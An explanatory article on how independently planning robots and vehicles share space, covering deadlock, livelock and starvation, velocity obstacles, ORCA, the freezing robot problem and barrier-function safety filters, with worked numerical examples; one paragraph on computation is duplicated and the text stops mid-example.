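# How independent robots and vehicles share space without a central coordinator: deadlock, oscillation and unfair yielding

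## The problem: separate goals in a shared space

Multi-robot navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with moving several machines through the same space without collisions. In a warehouse, one computer can often plan every route. Delivery robots on a pavement, drones from different operators and driverless cars on a public street usually have no such computer, so each one plans its own route, watches the others and adjusts. Researchers call this arrangement decentralised. Its typical problem is that the machines may avoid collisions but still fail to reach their destinations.

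Most of the difficulty appears in a very small case. Two identical robots arrive at a doorway at the same moment, from opposite sides. Only one fits through at a time, and each needs the doorway for 1 second. Whichever robot goes first loses no time, and the other loses 1 second. The total loss cannot be less than 1 second, because the robots cannot pass through at the same time. Their losses are equal only if the first robot also wastes a second after passing through, which doubles the total without helping either robot. The efficient outcome of a single meeting is therefore unequal, and nothing about the robots or the doorway determines which one should lose the time.

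Each robot here is an agent, a machine that chooses its own motion towards its own goal, in this case a spot on the other side of the wall. An agent's nominal motion is the motion it would choose if no other agent were present. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tight spaces, uses the closely related idea of a preferred trajectory, a path that a default planner produces by some criterion such as shortest distance or least time. Each agent also has a cost, a number that it tries to keep low, which might add up its distance from its goal, the abruptness of its control changes and its departure from the preferred path.

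Delay is an agent's travel time with others present minus its travel time alone, which Chandra and colleagues write as $D^i = T^i_{\text{SMG}} - T^i_{\text{solo}}$. The solo time is for the same agent in the same environment, using the same planning method, so the delay excludes any slowness the method would show on an empty floor. At the doorway, one robot is delayed by 1 second and the other by none, so the average is half a second whichever goes first. That is 5% of a trip that takes 10 seconds alone. The average would be the same if B gave way at every meeting, so fairness needs separate measures. A robot can also be delayed without stopping. People at a doorway seldom stop; one slows just enough for the other to go first. B can do the same by approaching a little more slowly, and its delay is still 1 second.

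### Safety and liveness

A robot at the door can fail by hitting the other robot or by never getting through. Computer scientists had names for these kinds of failure before roboticists needed them. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of property to prove about a program that runs several processes at once. These are safety properties (something will not happen) and liveness properties (something must happen). For moving agents, safety means that they never collide or come closer than a set distance, and liveness means that every agent eventually reaches its goal.

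Safety alone is easy to achieve, since two robots parked permanently on either side of the door are perfectly safe. Chandra and colleagues report that roboticists routinely see robots avoid every risk by not moving. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, point out that a sequence of actions can leave every agent stuck even if each action was feasible and safe when the agent took it.

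In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. If a run of a system violates a safety property, the violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied by some continuation of the run, whatever has happened so far. They also proved that every property of a run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

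Experimenters can see a collision on video, but they can't strictly observe a liveness failure, because a robot that has waited ten minutes might still move in the eleventh. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) counts a run as a success if all robots are on their goals at some finite time and safety holds until then. Any such test also needs a time limit, and a shorter limit will lower the success rate of a slow but sound method.

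Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, since a deadlock is a definite event that nothing afterward can undo. Roboticists treat it as a liveness property, because a deadlocked robot never reaches its goal. The two usages are compatible. An agent that deadlocks loses its liveness, but an agent can also avoid deadlock and still never reach its goal.

### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

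In a deadlock, agents stop before reaching their goals, and none will move again unless something outside changes. Two robots at the doorway can deadlock if each stops and waits for the other to go through, or if both drive into the frame and stop nose to nose.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a dissertation on warehouse robots, carries over four conditions that Coffman and colleagues published in 1971 for processes competing for a computer's resources. All four must hold for a deadlock:

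- only one user can have a resource at a time;
- users keep what they have while they wait for more;
- nobody can take a resource away by force;
- the waiting forms a circle.

The stubborn deadlock meets these conditions. Floor space is the resource, each robot occupies the patch that the other needs next, and neither can push the other back. Removing any one condition prevents the jam. One-way aisles in a warehouse, for example, remove the circular wait, but robots can then enter each aisle from only one end.

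In the polite deadlock, each robot will move only after the other does. The doorway is empty and neither robot holds anything the other needs, so this is not a deadlock over resources. Adding floor space would not help, because only a change in how the robots decide would resolve it.

A livelock is harder to spot, because the agents keep moving or adjusting but make no lasting progress. For example, both robots might move forward, detect each other, back off, find the doorway free and move forward again, all in step. Müller describes a warehouse case in which two storage machines need the same shelf location and each retreats indefinitely to make way for the other. Oscillation, in which the same pattern recurs, is the most common form of livelock, though agents can also make one avoidance manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier state.

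*db-LaCAM* (2025), which presents a motion planner for teams of robots, includes a working test for this. The planner tracks each robot's estimated remaining cost to its goal and flags the robot if that estimate alternately falls and rises. The test would catch the back-and-forth at the doorway, but it could miss a robot that wanders off for a long time before turning back. The paper also describes a case in which a robot's best move toward its goal keeps the group in livelock until one robot moves sideways.

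Starvation requires more traffic. One agent has to yield again and again while the others keep moving. Suppose a lone robot is on the right of the doorway, a new robot arrives on the left every second, and the lone robot yields to each one. The doorway is never idle, but the lone robot stays where it is until the stream ends. If the stream is 60 robots long, the lone robot is delayed by 60 seconds and the others are not delayed. Had the lone robot gone first, each of the 60 would have been delayed by 1 second, for the same total. A planner that minimizes only total delay would therefore rate the two outcomes equally. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from starvation as a liveness property, which an endless stream would violate because the lone robot would never arrive.

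### Why there is often nobody in charge

A central planner can easily resolve the doorway conflict by choosing one robot to go first, at random if necessary, and ordering the other to start a second later. Chandra and colleagues define centralised planning as a single authority deciding for all agents, which carry out its commands without generating their own. In decentralised planning, each agent decides for itself from what it senses or receives locally.

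The most obvious reason a central planner may be missing is that the robots or vehicles have different owners. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a standoff in Austin between three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, and no company could have given orders to all three. Lost communication is another reason, since a robot that cannot receive orders has to act without them.

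The third reason is computation. On a grid where each robot can wait or step in one of four directions, $k$ robots have $5^k$ joint options per time step. For ten robots, that is about 9.8 million. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, though.

Computation is another obstacle because the number of joint options grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a grid where each robot can wait or step in one of four directions, $k$ robots have $5^k$ joint options per time step. For ten robots, that is about 9.8 million.

 

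That growth affects planners that search for the best joint plan. Routing the robots one after another in a fixed order is fast, but it leaves robots late in the order waiting too long. Chandra and colleagues also cite solvers that handle thousands of robots in simplified worlds where space and time come in discrete steps. Better algorithms can reduce the computation, but they don't solve the problem of coordinating robots from three companies that share no dispatcher.

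Some methods combine independent decisions with joint planning. In the *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework*, each robot follows its own learned policy until a group jams. A planner then computes a short joint plan for that group only, on a small patch of grid, and the robots go back to deciding for themselves. Chandra and colleagues describe a related method that needs no planner in charge, even locally. All robots in range share their states, set up the same problem from the same data and run the same solver, so they reach the same answer. This works as long as they can exchange messages and all have that solver.

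### What "decentralised" leaves open

Taking away the central planner still leaves several things unsettled, and each of them changes the doorway problem.

If the robots can send each other messages, a single exchange of random numbers could set the passing order, the order in which they go through a contested space. If they cannot, each has to infer the others' intentions from their motion.

Robots and vehicles also differ in what they can sense. Chandra and colleagues describe a range from full knowledge of every agent's position, velocity and goal, through sensing only nearby agents, to treating other agents only as obstacles. Goals are usually hidden, so A may not know whether B wants to go through the doorway or park beside it.

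If robots A and B run the same program, A can work out what B would do in a given position. But if the program makes no random choices and the two robots have mirror-image views, they will make mirror-image moves, and neither will get ahead of the other. Different software removes this symmetry, but it also removes A's basis for predicting B.

Finally, the agents may be cooperative, with one common cost to reduce, or self-interested, each with its own. *Decentralized Social Navigation with Non-Cooperative Robots via Bi-Level Optimization* (2023) models the self-interested case by giving each robot a private priority, a number that scales its reward for reaching its goal and is unknown to the other robots. Chandra and colleagues give the example of an ambulance robot and a delivery robot at an intersection. Both can cross safely in either order, but the ambulance robot should go first, and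 the delivery robot may have no way of knowing that.

Sinhmar and colleagues address a demanding case in which agents exchange no messages, observe their neighbours only partially, have limited acceleration and braking, and can change in number at any time. Many other methods rely on stronger assumptions, and Chandra and colleagues complain that papers often leave such assumptions implicit. That makes guarantees hard to compare. For example, one method may need a radio link to avoid deadlock while another does not.

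### Social mini-games

Most of the time, agents in a shared space can ignore each other. Researchers therefore wanted a way to mark out the moments when they cannot, and *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a 2023 paper, supplied one that Chandra and colleagues adopt. Write $\widetilde{\Gamma}^i$ for the set of agent $i$'s preferred trajectories (there may be several equally good ones) and $\mathcal{C}^i(x^i_t)$ for the space that its body takes up at time $t$. A social mini-game occurs if there is a pair of agents $i$ and $j$, and an interval $[a,b]$ longer than some $\delta > 0$, such that for every $\Gamma^i$ in $\widetilde{\Gamma}^i$ and every $\Gamma^j$ in $\widetilde{\Gamma}^j$,

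$$\mathcal{C}^i(x^i_t) \cap \mathcal{C}^j(x^j_t) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [a,b].$$

Whichever of their preferred trajectories the two agents choose, their bodies would overlap for that whole period, so at least one agent has to give up its preferred trajectories.

The doorway qualifies because each robot's preferred trajectory runs through the same gap at the same moment, and there is no other gap. Chandra and colleagues describe two scenes that do not count. In one, the agents' trajectories never bring them to the same place at the same time, as when B reaches the doorway well after A has cleared it. In the other, one agent can avoid the conflict by switching to an equally preferred trajectory.

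That last exclusion is too broad for agents that cannot communicate, because they can also run into avoidable conflicts. If the wall has two equally convenient doors, a conflict-free pair of trajectories exists, with one robot at each door, so the definition does not apply. But two robots that choose independently may both pick the left door and meet there.

Chandra and colleagues also list some less strict signs of a social mini-game: a bottleneck (a place only one agent can use at a time), crossing flows of traffic, a blocked view, and conflicting objectives. They expect most cases to involve two to four agents, even in a crowded building, so their standard test scenes are small. The doorway tests whether agents can settle a passing order. The hallway has two-way traffic and tends to produce head-on deadlocks. At an intersection, agents arrive from different directions and have to anticipate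 one another. At a blind corner, agents see each other late, so their rule has to work with little time and space left.

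## Choosing a safe velocity, and why agents oscillate or freeze

Agents can observe their neighbours' positions and velocities without exchanging messages, and one large family of decentralised methods uses little else. Several times a second, each agent works out which velocities would lead to a collision and picks the best of the others. These methods are fast and, under their assumptions, safe. Whether the agents also reach their goals depends largely on how each one assumes its neighbours will react.

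### The velocity obstacle

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (Fiorini and Shiller, 1998) introduced the term "velocity obstacle" for the set of velocities an agent should avoid. The velocity obstacle that a neighbour B creates for an agent A contains every velocity of A that leads to a collision if B keeps its current velocity.

Suppose that A and B are discs with radii $r_A$ and $r_B$ at positions $p_A$ and $p_B$. Shrinking A to a point and enlarging B's radius to $r_A + r_B$ doesn't affect when they touch. Subtracting B's velocity from A's makes B stand still. Now draw a ray from A in the direction of the relative velocity $v_A - v_B$. If the ray hits the enlarged disc, the two will collide. The relative velocities for which this happens fill a cone between the two tangent lines from A to the disc. Shifting the cone by $v_B$ turns it into a set of velocities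 for A itself:

$$VO_{A|B}(v_B) = \{\, v_A : t\,(v_A - v_B) \in D(p_B - p_A,\; r_A + r_B) \text{ for some } t > 0 \,\}$$

Here $D(c, r)$ is the disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$.

For example, suppose two robots, each with a radius of 0.5 m, are 10 m apart from centre to centre and driving straight at each other, each at 1 m/s. The enlarged disc has a radius of 1 m, so the edges of the cone lie about 5.7 degrees to either side of the line between the robots. The relative velocity is 2 m/s along the middle of the cone, and the robots will collide after 4.5 seconds.

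With several neighbours, A has to stay out of all the cones at once. Its motors and brakes also limit which velocities it can reach before its next decision. Fiorini and Shiller proved that for one obstacle the safe, reachable velocities fall into at most three groups: those that pass in front of the obstacle, those that pass behind it and those that move away from it. With $m$ obstacles there are up to $3^m$ groups, each a different combination of these manoeuvres. Their example was an automated vehicle crossing from the fast lane of a freeway to an exit ramp.

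The full cone is too cautious because it rules out even velocities that would not cause a collision for ten minutes, and the agent will have many chances to change course before then. Fiorini and Shiller suggested considering only imminent collisions. Later methods do this with a time horizon $\tau$, so $t$ in the definition runs only from 0 to $\tau$. This rounds off the tip of the cone and allows slow approaches. The two robots have 9 m of free floor between their bodies, so with a horizon of 6 seconds they may approach each other at up to 1.5 m/s.

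This assumes that B keeps its velocity. If B turns or brakes for reasons unrelated to A, A can recompute the cone at the next interval. Recomputing does not help if B is running the same calculation about A.

### Why two careful agents swerve back and forth

Ten years later van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, showed what happens in that case. In the head-on example, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the cone is 0.2 m/s, almost entirely sideways. The robots then go through the following cycle:

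1. Both drive straight ahead. Each finds that it is on a collision course and that a change of 0.2 m/s in its own velocity would be enough to avoid it.
2. Both make that change, each towards its own right. The relative velocity has now moved by 0.4 m/s, twice as far as necessary.
3. Each robot checks its old velocity again. Since the other robot's swerve is enough to prevent the collision, driving straight ahead is safe, and it leads most directly to the goal. Both robots return to it.
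4. Both are driving straight ahead again, on a collision course, and they swerve again.

Van den Berg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the numbers in the example, using a symmetry in the definition of the velocity obstacle. The velocity $v_A$ lies in the velocity obstacle that B creates for A exactly when $v_B$ lies in the one that A creates for B. B chose its new velocity to be safe against A's old one, so A's old velocity is also safe against B's new one. The velocity that A gave up therefore always becomes available again as soon as B has moved aside.

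In open space each swerve leaves the robots a little further apart sideways, so they may get past each other on a zigzag course. With more agents the paths can become chaotic, as they did in a simulation where 12 agents started on a circle and each headed for the opposite point.

A similar problem occurs when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Van den Berg and colleagues call this a reciprocal dance and distinguish it from the oscillation above. In a dance, the two have not agreed on which side to pass, whereas the robots in the example swerve even though they chose compatible sides from the start.

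### Sharing the avoidance

The remedy is for each agent to do half the work. Instead of moving to a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, A moves to the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside it. The velocities that this rule excludes form the reciprocal velocity obstacle:

$$RVO_{A|B}(v_B, v_A) = \{\, v' : 2v' - v_A \in VO_{A|B}(v_B) \,\}$$

Geometrically, this is the same cone with its tip moved to $(v_A + v_B)/2$. In the head-on case the tip lies at zero, and A needs to change its velocity by only 0.1 m/s. If A adds a vector $u$ to its velocity, B subtracts $u$ from its own, so the average of the two velocities stays the same and the cone does not move. The straight-ahead velocities are still inside the cone at the next step, so neither robot goes back to its own.

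The safety proof requires both agents to pass on the same side, meaning both go to their own right or both go to their own left. Van den Berg and colleagues show that the agents will do so if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one.

The two robots can split the avoidance unequally, as long as their shares add up to one and both know the split. If one took a quarter and the other three quarters, they would change their velocities by 0.05 and 0.15 m/s.

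In simulation, the method handled 1,000 agents at more than ten updates a second on a 2008-era two-core processor. In another test, four groups of 25 agents swapped corners through narrow passages between square obstacles. The passages became very crowded, but every agent got through. According to the paper, a U-shaped obstacle could still trap agents, because each one heads straight for its goal.

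In a dense crowd, the cones can cover every velocity an agent can reach. The agent then has to choose a velocity inside a cone, so the proof no longer applies. It picks the one with the lowest penalty, which is the distance from its preferred velocity plus a term that grows as the expected collision gets nearer.

### ORCA

The proof for reciprocal velocity obstacles covers one pair of agents at a time, and the algorithm looks for a good velocity among 250 sampled candidates. Van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha improved on both in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), which introduced optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). ORCA replaces each cone with a straight line.

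Let $C^\tau$ be the set of relative velocities that lead to a collision between A and B within the horizon $\tau$. If the current relative velocity $v_A - v_B$ lies inside this set, ORCA finds the nearest point on its boundary. The vector from the current relative velocity to that point is $u$, the smallest change that avoids the collision:

$$u = \Big(\arg\min_{v \in \partial C^\tau} \lVert v - (v_A - v_B) \rVert\Big) - (v_A - v_B)$$

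Let $n$ be the unit vector that points straight out of $C^\tau$ at that boundary point. A takes responsibility for half of $u$, so its permitted velocities are

$$ORCA_{A|B} = \{\, v : \big(v - (v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u)\big) \cdot n \ge 0 \,\}$$

This is a half-plane whose edge passes through $v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u$. B's half-plane has its edge through $v_B - \tfrac{1}{2}u$ and faces the opposite way. If the relative velocity is already safe, the same formulas give the share of the remaining margin that each agent may use.

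The guarantee follows from adding the two conditions. If both agents pick velocities from their half-planes, their new relative velocity lies on the outer side of the line that touches $C^\tau$ at the chosen point. Because $C^\tau$ is convex, it lies entirely on the inner side, so the agents cannot collide within the next $\tau$ seconds.

Each neighbour gives A one half-plane. A must find the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that lies in every half-plane and does not exceed its maximum speed. This is a small variant of a linear program, which finds the best point that satisfies a set of straight-line constraints. The algorithm adds the half-planes one at a time in random order. If the best velocity so far satisfies the new half-plane, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, the new best velocity must lie on the boundary of the new half-plane, so the algorithm only has to search along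 that line. The expected running time grows in proportion to the number of neighbours.

Sometimes no velocity satisfies every half-plane. ORCA then picks the velocity that minimizes the largest violation, and collision avoidance is no longer guaranteed. If agents instead compute $u$ as though everyone were standing still, stopping is always permitted, so there is always a solution. But agents that are close together then choose such low speeds that an entire dense crowd can deadlock. ORCA's designers considered this approach but preferred to use the agents' current velocities and give up the guarantee in dense crowds.

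ORCA's guarantee also assumes that every agent follows the same rule and takes its share of the avoidance. Each agent must know its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes accurately and be able to adopt its new velocity almost at once. Some of these conditions are hard to meet outside a simulator. In the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) tried to run reciprocal velocity obstacles on a robot in a university dining hall. The pedestrian tracks were noisy, and the robot sometimes seemed not to respond to a single person walking straight at it. Smoothing the tracks did not help. People also don't choose their velocities by the rule the method assumes, and Trautman judged the method unsafe even with one pedestrian.

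The last objection doesn't apply among robots that all run the same program. In *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, Snape, van den Berg and colleagues developed a version for robots that sense their surroundings without communicating. It makes the cone lopsided, so an agent must do half the avoidance if it passes on the expected side and all of it if it switches sides, which discourages reciprocal dances.

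### Head-on in the open and at a doorway

In the head-on example with a 6-second horizon, the relative velocity of 2 m/s is 0.2 m/s from either edge of the cone. Slowing down would take a larger change of 0.5 m/s, from a closing speed of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. ORCA therefore picks the sideways change, and each robot makes half of it, 0.1 m/s. Each then moves forward at 0.99 m/s and sideways at just under 0.1 m/s. After 5 seconds each has moved half a metre to the side, and the robots just touch as they pass. In practice the programmer would enter a radius slightly larger than the real one to leave a gap.

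The left and right edges of the cone are equally far away, so there are two smallest changes, and the rule allows either. If A goes to its left and B to its right, both move towards the same side of the room. Their relative velocity still points straight down the middle of the cone, so the tie recurs at the next step.

A shared convention, such as "in a tie, go to your own right", settles this. In practice, a small offset between the robots' paths usually settles it too, because it makes one edge of the cone nearer than the other. Both robots will then pick the same edge, provided their sensors agree about the offset. Chandra and colleagues measure the symmetry of a meeting by the angle between the line joining the two agents and their relative velocity. This angle is zero in the head-on case.

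The convention of moving to one's own right works because both robots need to do the same thing to pass each other, so identical programs are an advantage. At a doorway, one robot has to go while the other waits, so a rule that makes both do the same thing cannot work.

Suppose the robots face each other across a doorway 1.1 m wide, each lined up with the opening, with a 1 m gap between their bodies. To pass side by side, they would need their centres 1 m apart, but inside the frame each centre can move only 5 cm to either side, so they can avoid a collision only by slowing down. With a 6-second horizon, ORCA allows them to close at a sixth of the remaining gap per second, which starts at about 17 cm/s, or 8 cm/s each. The permitted speed falls as the gap shrinks. The robots are 5 cm apart after 18 seconds and less than a tenth of a millimetre apart after a minute, by which time both have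 effectively stopped in the doorway.

The robots never touch, so ORCA's guarantee holds throughout. Either robot could also back out at any step without breaking the constraint. But each robot picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it prefers, and its preferred velocity points through the door, so it always chooses a tiny forward speed over reversing. If B did all the avoiding, A would drive on and B would have to back out, but nothing in their positions or velocities determines that it should be B. Researchers have proved that safety filters, a related type of controller, can come to rest in the same way.

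### The freezing robot problem

ORCA's agents assume that others will do their share to avoid collisions. A more common approach to moving among people has been to predict where each person will go and then plan a path around the predictions. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this leads to the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. A feasible path usually exists, because people would make room for the robot.

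Uncertainty about where people will move seems the most likely cause of freezing. A simple predictor assumes that a person will keep walking at the same speed, with some random variation, so the region where the person might be grows the further ahead it looks. With a dozen people, these regions soon cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise, or had the planner treat them as more precise than they were.

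Trautman argues in the thesis that better prediction of individuals cannot solve the freezing problem in general. Suppose that the planner knows exactly where each person will walk. It scores each path by its length plus penalties for collisions, and picks the path with the lowest score. Because the people's paths and the floor area are fixed, each additional person leaves the robot less room. In a dense enough crowd, every path has a high score, and uncertainty can only make things worse, because it spreads each person over more of the floor. The argument shows that better prediction only moves the point at which freezing begins, but not that a robot will freeze at any particular density, since a dense crowd might still leave a lane open. For example, if a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, it has to go all the way around them even with perfect predictions, although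 any of them would have stepped aside.

The argument depends on treating people's paths as fixed whatever the robot does, and Trautman and Krause drop that assumption. Their planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths together. Trautman rejects the alternative of predicting how people will react to each path the robot might take, because the planner would then act as if it controlled the crowd, making the robot pushy and possibly dangerous.

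The model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over the whole future path of each person and of the robot. It then multiplies these distributions by a factor that makes near-collisions unlikely. For each pair of agents at each future moment, the factor is

$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. The number $h$ sets how far apart people like to stay, and $\alpha$, which Trautman set between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. To plan, the computer draws many combinations of paths from the separate distributions, weights each by the product of these factors, and finds the most probable combination. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and then the process starts again. If a person does not make room, the new observations gradually outweigh the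 assumption that they will, and the robot goes around.

This resembles reciprocal velocity obstacles, because in both the robot plans by assuming that others will help avoid a collision. But the joint model learns how people walk from recorded data instead of requiring them to follow a fixed rule.

### Testing the remedy

Trautman and Krause tested the method on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. The thesis describes one such test, which used just over 8 minutes of video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner received the start and goal of a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd, and had to find its own way among the other people. Trautman compared it with the pedestrian and with a planner that predicted each person separately, measuring path length and the closest approach to anyone else. Both were measured in pixels, with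 13 pixels being about the width of a person's shoulders.

| | Mean path length (pixels) | Mean closest approach (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prediction | 370 | 23 |
| Real pedestrians | 378 | 21 |
| Separate prediction | 403 | 28 |

These averages come from the thesis's table of individual runs. The joint planner's advantage over the pedestrians is small for a sample of ten runs. The planner with separate predictions typically went around the outside of the crowd, and its paths were about 9% longer than the joint planner's. In two runs it still came within 13 pixels of someone.

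People in a recording can't react to a robot, so the test showed only that the joint planner could anticipate the room they had made for the real pedestrian. To find out whether people would also make room for a robot, Trautman tested one in a cafeteria at lunchtime.

In the trials, the robot had to travel 6 m through a crowded dining hall at Caltech at no more than 0.3 m/s. Ceiling cameras tracked everyone, and the planner predicted the movements of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman followed a few metres behind and stopped the robot if a collision seemed imminent, in which case the run counted as unsafe.

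The planner with separate predictions was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The basic joint planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also guessed which food counter each person was heading for was unsafe in 19% of 108. The planner with separate predictions often directed the robot along the edge of the room to avoid the crowd, but the robot did not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the wall. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all of these planners were consistently unsafe.

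A fourth planner, which only adjusted its speed along a straight line, froze in dense crowds. It hardly moved until enough people had left, and it never completed a run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators driving the robot by remote control completed 85 runs without an emergency stop.

These are large differences, but the person who had developed the joint planner also decided when a run was unsafe, and knew which planner was running. Trautman acknowledges that people may also have made more room because someone was walking behind the robot. That would affect every planner, but would most help those that relied on people making room. The thesis reports that the best planner did about as well as human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), a journal version of the study, lowers this figure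 to 0.8.

### Freezing in recent work

*HiCrowd* (2026) still lists freezing as a key challenge, sixteen years after Trautman and Krause named the problem. It takes a different approach, in which the robot follows people who are going its way, and combines a learned policy with a planner that looks a short time ahead. The paper reports much less freezing on recorded and simulated crowds, while the methods it compared tended to get stuck when a dense stream of people came the other way. The robot also got through real pedestrian flows without retraining. Following a crowd is of little use at a doorway with only one other robot, because there is no flow to join.

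Other recent results show a tradeoff between freezing and collisions. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that samples many possible trajectories and favours those that avoid places people are likely to enter. It had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of runs that timed out rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser. In the densest setting, its average path was about 30% longer than that of a baseline planner, which did collide with people.

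The paper distinguishes this from the classical freezing problem, which it defines as having no collision-free path at the current moment. Its robot has such a path but waits because of predicted risks. The distinction is narrower than these definitions suggest. Trautman and Krause also described planners that stop because of where people might go, and the new planner stalls because the predicted risk covers most of the floor.

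The robot in *EvoPlan* (2026) did the opposite, and kept moving at the expense of safety. In a simulated factory with 10 people walking around, it stayed about 1 m away from everyone and never collided. As the number rose to 50, it kept moving by passing closer to people, and had about 2.5 collisions per run. The density with 50 people was only 0.041 people per square metre, about a twentieth of the level at which the planners at Caltech broke down. Density figures from different studies are hard to compare, because an average over a whole factory floor doesn't show the clusters in which the robot had trouble.

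*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) makes a related criticism, that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or test the method at densities beyond those it was developed for. A method that appears to solve freezing may not have been tested in a crowd dense enough to cause it.

Joint prediction also leaves the doorway unresolved when both agents are robots. With separate predictions, each robot predicts that the other will drive through the door, so both wait in the polite deadlock. With joint predictions, two plans are equally probable, one where A goes first and one where B does. Trautman notes the same ambiguity when two people walk straight at each other and evading to either side is equally likely. A robot that meets a person can start on one plan and watch what the person does. Two robots running the same program may both start by trying to go first, see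 that this isn't working, and both switch to yielding.

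## Safety filters and the proof that they can stall

Two ORCA robots stop in a doorway because each keeps choosing the permitted velocity closest to the one it prefers. Control engineers have built the same principle into a more general tool, the safety filter. A robot's ordinary controller plans as if no other robot existed, and the filter passes on its safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command. A designer can add such a filter to almost any controller and prove, under stated assumptions, that the robot will not collide. The same mathematics also shows that the filter can halt robots permanently, even on an open floor.

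### How the filter works

Most safety filters rely on a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the limit. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use a simple one for two robots whose centres are a distance $d$ apart and must stay at least $D_s$ apart:

$$h = d^2 - D_s^2$$

Forbidding $h$ to fall at all would keep the robots safe, but they could then never approach each other. The filter instead limits how fast $h$ may fall:

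$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The designer chooses the positive number $\gamma$. When the robots are far apart, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as $h$ does. Even if $h$ always falls as fast as the rule allows, it shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero.

This condition involves both robots' velocities, but each robot controls only its own. Grover and colleagues therefore give each robot half of the permitted closing speed, so neither may move towards the other faster than $\gamma h/(4d)$. With $D_s = 1$ m and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the limit is about 2.5 m/s at a distance of 10 m, 0.375 m/s at 2 m and just under 0.05 m/s at 1.1 m.

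Several times a second, robot $i$ then solves a small optimisation problem. Let $\hat{u}_i$ be its nominal velocity and $p_i$ its position:

$$\min_{u_i} \lVert u_i - \hat{u}_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (p_j - p_i) \cdot u_i \le \tfrac{\gamma}{4} h_{ij} \ \text{ for every other robot } j$$

Each neighbour rules out a half-plane of velocities, as in ORCA, but here the half-plane's edge is always at right angles to the line between the two robots. With one neighbour, the filter therefore only reduces the robot's speed towards that neighbour and never adds sideways movement. When two robots with this filter meet head-on in the open, they only brake, whereas ORCA robots would veer.

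### Where the safety proof needs care

The proof above assumes that robots can change their velocity instantly. For robots with limited acceleration, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) uses a barrier that compares the closing speed with the highest closing speed from which the robots could still stop $D_s$ apart if both braked. The robot that can accelerate more does more of the avoiding.

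Sharing the work of avoiding collisions is necessary for safety as well as fairness. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) reports simulations of agents that each took full responsibility for avoiding the others, like defensive drivers. Two still collided on crossing paths because each treated speeding up as safe, on the assumption that the other would not accelerate.

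Splitting the responsibility in half fixes this for two agents, but a third can bring the problem back. In another of their simulations, two agents passed a stationary one from opposite sides. The middle agent could not do its half of the avoidance for both, so its optimisation had no solution. Its fallback was to brake, which had no effect because it was already stationary. The other two still relied on it to do its half, and the agents collided.

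*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that extra caution about braking cannot make pairwise barriers safe for teams of every size. If the designer assumes that robots can brake with only a fraction $\theta$ of their real strength, any row of more than $1 + 1/\theta$ robots still has states in which every pair's barrier is positive but a collision is unavoidable. When $\theta = 1/2$, this can happen with four robots in a row.

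### Two robots on one line

Grover and colleagues analyse two robots that face each other on a line, each with its goal on that line beyond the other's starting point. The nominal controller drives each robot straight towards its goal at a speed equal to the robot's gain, a constant, times the remaining distance. They prove that for any positive gains, both robots come to rest $D_s$ apart and short of their goals, so even a robot with a much higher gain cannot force its way past.

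For example, suppose robots A and B start 10 m apart and each has a goal 12 m ahead. A's gain is 0.1 per second and B's is 0.05, so A sets off at 1.2 m/s and B at 0.6 m/s. With $D_s = 1$ m and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the proof's three phases run as follows:

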